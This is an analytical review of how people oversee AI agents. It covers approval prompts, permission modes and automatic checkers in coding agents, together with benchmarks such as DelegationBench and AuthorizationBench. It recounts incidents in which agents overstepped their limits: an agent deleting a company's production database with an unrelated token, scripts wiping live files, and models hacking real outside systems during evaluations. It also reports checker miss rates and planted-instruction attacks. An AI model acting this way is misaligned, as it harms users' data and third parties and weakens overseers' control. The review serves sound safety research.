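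The distinction between a failed assistant and a failed plant matters for AI agents too. A working agent can help a shop's staff sort out the backlog when the payment system goes down, but if the agent has been refunding the wrong customers, staff have to notice without its help. In a talk for NASA, Wickens argued that designers can reduce the problems of highly automated systems through transparency, showing people enough of what the automation is doing to keep them aware of the situation.

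### Planning and execution by an AI agent

Older experiments usually left at least one stage to a person. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI takes over all four stages at once, and that nobody knows whether the older findings apply to untrained users who can ask it for anything.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave some of this work back to users. Their agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's. It first wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into a simulated action, such as setting an alarm or making a payment.

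The experiment had 248 participants in four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could check each action and change it, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks. The agent's initial plans contained mistakes for the first three tasks and were good for the other three. The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

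| Task | Initial plan | User does neither | User edits plan only | User checks actions only | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
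| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages are too close to show that any arrangement is better overall, but some individual tasks show clear effects. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but most missed the problem. Those who saw only the actions had no way to add the missing transaction, so checking every action did not help them.

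Editing lowered the quality of all three plans that were already good, and on the alarm task it also significantly reduced the success rate. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Only users who could check the agent's actions could correct this, and most of them didn't.

Taking part also did not make users better at telling the agent's good plans from bad ones. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a worse one. About half of the answers were right in every group. For the three flawed plans, only 3% to 27% were right, so the great majority of users trusted them. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Users who were more involved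 reported more mental effort and less confidence.

Automation bias could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the task. The plans were long and tidy, and participants had to learn an unusual rule about one action per step.

### More recent studies of oversight

The usefulness of a check may depend on when people make it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming intermediate steps with confirming only at the end. It kept the agent's speed and accuracy the same in both conditions, so that differences in the results would come from the timing of the checks. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), earlier research on where to put such checkpoints found that users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because one early mistake can spread and force them to start again.

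But more frequent checks are useful only if people know what to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which people worked on a task with an agent whose solution had a defect that produced no obvious sign of failure. In one task, the defect was in the refund logic, and rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily have exposed it. In 23 instances, people ran only general checks like these. Some saw evidence of a defect and still failed to fix it. People did better in the second round, so such oversight may improve with practice.

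*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) is more encouraging about human involvement, citing research in which agents performed better when they worked with real or simulated users. Simulated users make it easier to test many arrangements. *HAS-Bench* (2026), for example, mainly uses GPT-4.1 to play the user at three levels of participation. But a model may not get bored, or trust a plan because it looks tidy, as a person would, so such tests could make oversight look more reliable than it is.

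### Stages and parameters

The experiments that automate one stage at a time give a reason to keep people involved in choosing actions. But who gets a refund, how much and when are all decided in that stage, so a shop can't use these experiments to work out whether its staff should pick the customers or the amounts.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), an older experiment, came closer to separating parameters. A computer found and identified a target and the pilot controlled weapon release, so the pilot delegated the target but kept the timing and the decision to fire at all. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation, and the researchers concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release. But they did not test the reverse, in which the pilot picks the target and the computer decides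 when to fire, so the benefit might come from keeping any part of the task.

Several airlines began with rigid levels of automation and later dropped them, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, and the combinations did not fit a single ranking. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

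The stage at which a person approves an AI agent's work determines which parameters they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later action. A plan to "refund the customers with faulty kettles" might leave the names and sums until later.

Such details caused many of the failures in the experiment by He and colleagues. Of 717 attempts that had a top-quality plan, 235 still ended with a wrong result. In about 115 of these, the agent chose the right type of action but filled in at least one value wrongly. In about 114, it failed to produce a valid action at some step, and in only about six it chose the wrong type of action. The values included everything a tool needed, such as amounts, dates and account numbers. He and colleagues did not separate them, so paying the wrong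 sum and paying from the wrong account counted as the same kind of error.

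## Coding agents: what people decide and what the agent decides

Programmers who use a coding agent, which edits a project's files and runs commands, decide for themselves which parts of a task to keep, whereas in a laboratory study the experimenter decides. Anthropic, which sells one of these agents, has published two studies of what its users choose.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people ran with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a language model read each session, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The model also classified each decision as planning (the aim of the work, the general approach and the test for when it is finished) or execution (such as the choice of files,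 code and commands). On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions.

Users therefore mostly set the goal and the stopping condition themselves. Claude probably chose most of the targets, because picking which files to change counts as execution. But the 20% is an average over very different decisions, so users may have picked the files more often than they decided what code to write.

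A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the user wrote a prompt and Claude responded with around 10 actions on average. Claude took about 8 actions per turn even when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

These figures don't show that handing over the planning made Claude work for longer. A request for a whole new program needs more actions than a one-line fix, whoever does the planning. The number of actions also varied with the user's expertise, from about 5 per prompt for novices to about 12 for experts.

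The records are even less useful for explaining failures. Anthropic found that novices in the subject reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. That comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation, but it doesn't compare sessions by how much the user delegated. To learn whether delegating a decision causes failures, someone would have to give similar users the same tasks and vary who makes that decision, as Lee and colleagues did with the stake at the slot machine.

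The measurements also have problems. Anthropic checked its work-type labels against automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. But logs can't show whose idea a change was, so Anthropic relies on a model's reading of the transcript for that, and it reports only that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on the majority of sessions. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after the sessions, so code that passed its tests and broke a week later would count as a success. The study leaves out runs without a person present, which are a substantial share of use.

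### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Users give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

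Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely, because experienced users no longer get a prompt they can refuse. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

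Users interrupt Claude for reasons besides correcting it. In a sample of interruptions that Claude itself classified, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32% of cases. In 17%, they found Claude slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

Claude also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. In Safin and Balta's terms these are escalations, so they protect the user only if the agent recognises when to stop, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not. Since then, Anthropic has added an auto mode, described below, which nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, according to the company's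 current documentation.

### How the scaffold divides permission

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls for Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox mode sets what the agent can do, and the operating system enforces it. The approval policy sets when the agent has to ask for approval.

OpenAI lists three common choices for each control. The sandbox can be read-only, allow changes within the project's folder (the "workspace"), or impose no restrictions. The agent can ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. Users can combine the two controls freely, which creates more pairs of designs that can't be ranked on a single scale. For example, one agent might never ask but only be able to read files, while another can edit the workspace but asks before running untrusted commands.

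Claude Code's main control is a permission mode, which sets what the agent may do without asking. In Manual mode, it asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Other modes accept file edits automatically, allow only planning, or skip nearly all checks. The "don't ask" mode refuses every action that would otherwise have needed approval. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode.

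Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, but Anthropic warns that it restricts only shell commands (text commands to the operating system) and is not enough by itself for unattended runs.

Within these frameworks, both products divide permission in several ways:

- **Tool and command.** A Claude Code user can remove a tool completely or forbid particular commands. At OpenAI, Codex may look up a proposed code change without approval, and other rules block dangerous commands or require approval for them, according to OpenAI (2026).
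- **Folder.** Codex can write only to the workspace by default, and even there it can't alter the folder that holds the project's version history. Anthropic's sandbox likewise limits shell commands to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds.
- **Network.** Codex starts with network access off. For its own staff, OpenAI allows a list of expected sites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.
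- **Reversibility.** Codex always requires approval for an outside tool that declares itself destructive, which helps only if the tool's maker labelled it correctly. It also recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo. In auto mode, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it, and tells the reviewing model what it found.
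- **Turns and spending.** Claude Code can cap both, but Anthropic offers these caps only for non-interactive runs, and there is no limit on turns by default.

The spending cap covers the cost of running the model, not other things the agent might spend money on. It relies on an estimate, and Anthropic advises users to leave headroom because spending can exceed the cap. The count also restarts from zero when someone resumes a conversation, so a $5 cap on a conversation that the user resumes three times allows about $20 in total.

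The next table sorts the settings by parameter.

| Parameter | What Claude Code can fix | What Codex can fix | What the model still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user can approve or edit a plan before any file changes | The user can discuss a plan in read-only mode | How to interpret a vague request |
| Target | Permitted tools, commands, folders and network sites | Permitted commands, folders and network sites | The file or record within those limits |
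| Amount | The checker blocks mass deletion of cloud storage by default | The automatic reviewer checks for destructive actions | How many files to change, and how much of each |
| Timing | A pause for approval before selected actions | A pause for approval before selected actions | The order and pace of everything else |
| Revision | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode goes back to asking the user | Another approval when a new attempt leaves the sandbox, unless the user has approved that type of action for the session | Whether and how to retry after a failure |
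| Stopping rule | A maximum number of turns or amount of spending, in non-interactive runs | Not covered by the sandbox or approval settings | Whether the work is finished |

Both products restrict the target much more tightly than the amount. Their permissions are mostly set by command and place, not quantity, so an agent that is allowed to edit one file in a folder can usually edit all of them. The target is still only partly fixed, because the agent can choose the wrong file within the right folder.

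Claude Code's documentation also shows that a limit set in the software is more reliable than one given in the instructions. If a user writes "don't push" (meaning that Claude should not send its changes to the shared copy of the project), the reviewing model will block matching actions. But it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. A deny rule is stored in the settings, so shortening the conversation doesn't remove it, and it applies in every mode.

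### Approving every action

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before most commands and edits unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoided the prompts by starting in the mode that skips nearly all checks.

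People who approve nearly every command may still be reviewing carefully. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, and suggests that they look at plans more critically. The difference could also arise because a plan contains more to disagree with.

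Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the checker alone.

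Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. The experiment shows that approval can fail badly as a safeguard, but the failure rate is probably lower when people are protecting their own work.

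### The automatic checker's errors

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without review, apart from a few protected locations. Most other actions go to the checker. Anthropic tested an early version of the checker and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

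At a rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one mistaken block in a session with 40 such actions is about 15% (1 − 0.996⁴⁰), if the errors are independent. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because Claude receives the reason for it and can try a different approach.

The 17% is much less certain because it represents about nine misses in 52 actions. Even if those actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

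In other tests, the checker's miss rate was 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, 11% in the experiment with paid testers, and 7% on attacks devised with the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened the checker. These rates do not form a trend, because the tests used different actions and the checker changed between them.

Anthropic says such a checker is much safer than skipping all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

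Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it reviews only requests that already need approval, such as those to leave the sandbox. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. Auto-review's safety therefore depends more on how well someone set the sandbox's boundaries.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which planted hostile instructions in material the agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The test used neither company's browser safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

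### When an agent should ask

A checker is less important if the agent asks when it should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this on ten models with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes to move an image to the trash in one version, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and proposes to delete it permanently in the other.

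Three computer science students labelled every scenario, and at least two of them agreed on 149. The first three columns of figures below compare each model's answers with the majority label. The last two show how often each model asked the user in 48 of the scenarios, first when judging a proposed action and then when doing the task itself with simulated tools.

| Model | Agreed with the students | Acted when they would not | Held back when they would act | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
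|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 43.8% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 41.5% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 38.5% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
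| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

An agent that always asked for permission, without using any judgment, would have matched the students' choices 47.7% of the time, and the weakest model did only slightly better. The students are also an imperfect standard, since each agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios.

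Agreement can also be misleading. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain risky words and phrases about missing information. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' answers changed in between 46% and 71% of them.

The models reacted most to whether the user had requested the action. When the instruction no longer covered the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The students were more lenient. In 8 of the 12 cases, most of them would still have acted. Making an action irreversible had a smaller effect, of 17 to 63 points. The results for stakes and reversibility are less reliable, because about half of those pairs also changed something else.

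The last two columns of the table may matter most to a deployer. Every model asked less often when it was doing the work than when it was judging someone else's proposal, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most, had the largest drop. The experiment does not show why, but when acting, the models had to construct the action themselves, and the prompt never mentioned permission. Still, a high score for judging proposals is poor evidence that an agent will stop and ask during a task.

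### The cost of asking too often

Needless questions take up time and can make the useful ones less effective. If 3 of every 100 actions deserved a question, which is the share of permission requests that Claude Code's users refuse, the error rates in the table imply that GPT-5.6 Sol would stop needlessly about 19 times and correctly once or twice. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would stop needlessly about 28 times and correctly two or three times. More than nine in ten of each model's stops would be unnecessary. *DelegationBench* uses deliberately difficult cases, so the models should make fewer mistakes on routine commands. But when nearly all actions are harmless, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the rate of false alarms is low. The paid testers also became less likely to notice a dangerous command as they saw more prompts.

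Agents would prompt people far less often if they asked only about actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. Claude classified the actions from limited context, so the true share could be higher.

The wording of a question also affects how much work it makes for the user. Pochampally answered the models' questions with a fixed message telling them to go ahead. The model then acted 97.5% of the time after a simple request for permission, but only 33% of the time after a question about timing, because "go ahead" doesn't answer "now or later?" The user would have to reply again.

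Clear rules reduced both kinds of error. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that settled whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were simple and mostly artificial, so they don't show that a model would still apply the policy after hours of work.

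## Agents that act on the wrong target

A coding agent confined to certain folders and commands can still pick the wrong file, job or database, even when the user wanted that kind of action. In its account of how it built Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job" without specifying which one. The agent guessed, picking the job with the closest name.

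### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes the software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent then sent a single request, which deleted the volume with the production (live)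 data in nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, so PocketOS went back to a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, car-rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

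The agent made at least four separate decisions on the way to the loss.

| Decision | What the agent chose | What would have happened if a person or a rule had fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | To delete a volume because of a credential error | No deletion |
| Credential | To use a token from an unrelated file | The request fails, unless the agent finds another token |
| Target | A volume that held production data | The agent might still have deleted test data, but not the live database |
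| Whether to ask | To go ahead | No loss, if the person recognised the volume and refused |

Withholding any one of the first three would probably have saved the database, so it is more useful to ask which one a deployer could have reliably withheld than to call one of them the cause.

PocketOS had tried to restrict the agent's methods with written rules. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes them as a ban on destructive or irreversible commands that nobody had explicitly requested. But the rule the agent later quoted mentions only git commands, which manage a project's version history. Its wording didn't cover deleting a volume, although that is much worse than any command it mentions, as the agent acknowledged when Crane asked it to explain itself.

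It would have been hard to keep the choice of target from the agent by instruction. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If so, telling it to touch nothing outside staging would have made no difference, because it believed it was acting only on staging. But this explanation is weak evidence, because a model asked to account for its behaviour will write something plausible whether or not it matches what led to the action.

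A token without permission to delete volumes would have blocked the request, regardless of the model's reasoning. Crane says Railway offered no such token and gave every token full permissions. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

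Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that work in fewer places, but he doesn't say that they limit what someone can do with them there. If PocketOS needed the token for its live site's domains, a token confined to production could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Railway did have finer permissions, but it designed them for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

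TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* noted that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. His view is supported by a difference in how Railway handled deletions. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface too.

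### Names that lead somewhere else

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer has since deleted the post, which was the story's only source.

A developer asked an AI agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that point to another place on the disk. These pointed to the live files. The agent cleaned up with a script it had written, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, and the script followed the pointers. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300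 were supposed to go. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that it also destroyed the project's version history, so the developer could not recover the files from there.

This mistake differed from the guess about the job because the agent had the right folder. The folder's contents led out of the test environment, and the script didn't check where they led. A limit on the amount could have caught the mistake. Someone who expected to delete 7,300 files and saw a count of 55,550 would have known something was wrong with the target. The script deleted nearly 470 live files a second, too fast for anyone watching to notice in time.

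Home directories, which hold all of a user's files, are another recurring victim:

- In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis of a case in which Claude Code had listed three project folders for deletion and added the home directory at the end.
- Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the home directory for a temporary backup.
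- In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent's task was to test protections against exactly this, and a clash between variables in the code led to the loss.

These stories became public because the losses were spectacular, so they say nothing about how often agents choose the wrong target.

### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

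An agent can also be wrong about whether a target is real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic added a fourth case on 9 September. Its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed that case, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

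In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. They also ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's released products, which is normal for such tests.

In a sealed simulation, a model is allowed to attack anything it can reach. The testers had in effect relied on the network's boundary to limit the permitted targets, so when that boundary turned out to be open, the permitted targets included other people's computers.

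The false briefing explains only part of the behaviour. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it judged their conduct misaligned. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats a case at the UK AI Security Institute separately, because the testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In October, the institute reported that it had replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Giving a model correct information about a target therefore does not always protect the target.

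### How often agents exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. They expanded these cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Each task has an instruction, a test for completion and a list of actions the instruction doesn't permit. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum but not post there. The simulated environment leaves both the permitted and the forbidden route open, and a simulated user answers only when the agent asks.

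Four models ran every task at low and high reasoning effort in three scaffolds, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Of these runs, 19.2% contained an out-of-authorization action, and the rate for a single configuration ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. The table combines the three scaffolds, and its last three columns also combine both levels of effort.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Runs in which it asked the user before finishing | Out of authorization when it asked | Out of authorization when it didn't |
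|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 46% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8% | 2.1% | 21.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30% | 18.4% | 25.9% |
| All | 19.3% | 19.1% | 32% | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one. They built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each one, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. However, the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it misses any others.

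At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions less often and Claude Sonnet 5 did so more often, so more reasoning made no difference overall.

The same tasks also seem to go wrong repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and at least one run exceeded its authorization in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. If every run had the same independent 19.2% chance of doing so, that share would be about 47% (1 − 0.808³). So failure depends heavily on the particular situation, and a deployer who finds one failure can expect it to recur.

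Whether the forbidden action did direct harm mattered less. In matched pairs of tasks, agents took it in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures led agents to take forbidden actions more often than malicious instructions planted in the material did (23.5% against 17.6%). Defences against attackers will not catch an agent that misunderstands an honest request.

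Agents that consulted the user exceeded their instructions less often, but this doesn't show that asking was the reason. The agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked on tasks where they were already being careful. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both consulted the user and exceeded its instructions, it asked nothing until after its first forbidden action, too late to prevent it. The simulated user also knew exactly what to forbid and refused it every time, which a busy person might not do.

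### Pressures that lead to the wrong target

AuthorizationBench sorts the pressures on an agent into 14 "situational triggers". Some concern the goal, such as an instruction with two incompatible aims, some concern the method, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, and two are malicious. Five of the others can lead an agent directly to the wrong target, as these examples from the refund shop show.

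| Trigger | How the target goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague scope | The instruction doesn't say which things it covers | "Refund the kettle orders" could mean the faulty kettles or all of them |
| A similar or urgent item nearby | The agent acts on something next to the real target | It refunds an angry customer from another queue |
| Information from another session | The agent relies on old details without checking them | It reuses yesterday's customer number |
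| More input than the model can keep track of | An early detail that set the boundary gets lost | After 900 complaints, it forgets that staff excluded wholesale customers |
| A changed technical environment | A name or default setting no longer means what the documentation says | An account labelled "test" now pays out real money |

Another trigger, an ambiguous phrase, can affect the target or any other parameter. Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate rate for each trigger, so it's unclear how much of the 19.2% involved a wrong target.

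### Overeager coding agents

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 programming scenarios in which a harmless request leaves room to do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. An agent counts as overeager if, without authority, it changes something or reads certain sensitive files. That includes acting on the wrong target but also other offences, such as bypassing a safety check.

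In about 7,500 runs, the rate depended heavily on the product built around the model. This table covers the three models that Qu and colleagues tested in all four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
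| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three ran with permissive settings. Asking did not visibly reduce the share of tasks it completed, but Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out, which may have inflated that share.

OpenHands had no such advantage in AuthorizationBench, where its rate was 18.1%, against 19.7% and 19.6% for the other two scaffolds. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks used different models and tasks. But AuthorizationBench left the forbidden actions open in every scaffold by design, so the result fits Qu and colleagues' view that OpenHands did well on the other benchmark because of its permission policy.

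Qu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to state what the agent may do, by comparing prompts with and without such a statement on 76 scenarios in Claude Code. Without it, the overeager rate rose from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they had picked these scenarios by hand, and when they varied four other features at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating what the agent may do probably helps, but it's unclear by how much.

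The absolute rates need some caution too. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had marked as overeager were not. These errors all occurred in one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it steered each agent towards the scenarios most likely to produce that behaviour, so its figure is higher than a fixed set of scenarios would give.

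### Regret without an error

Users can object to an action even when the agent did it well and on the right target. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview.

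The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 named the missing confirmation as a risk, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses a broader category, "agentic delegation failures", for any case where an agent doesn't behave as users expect.

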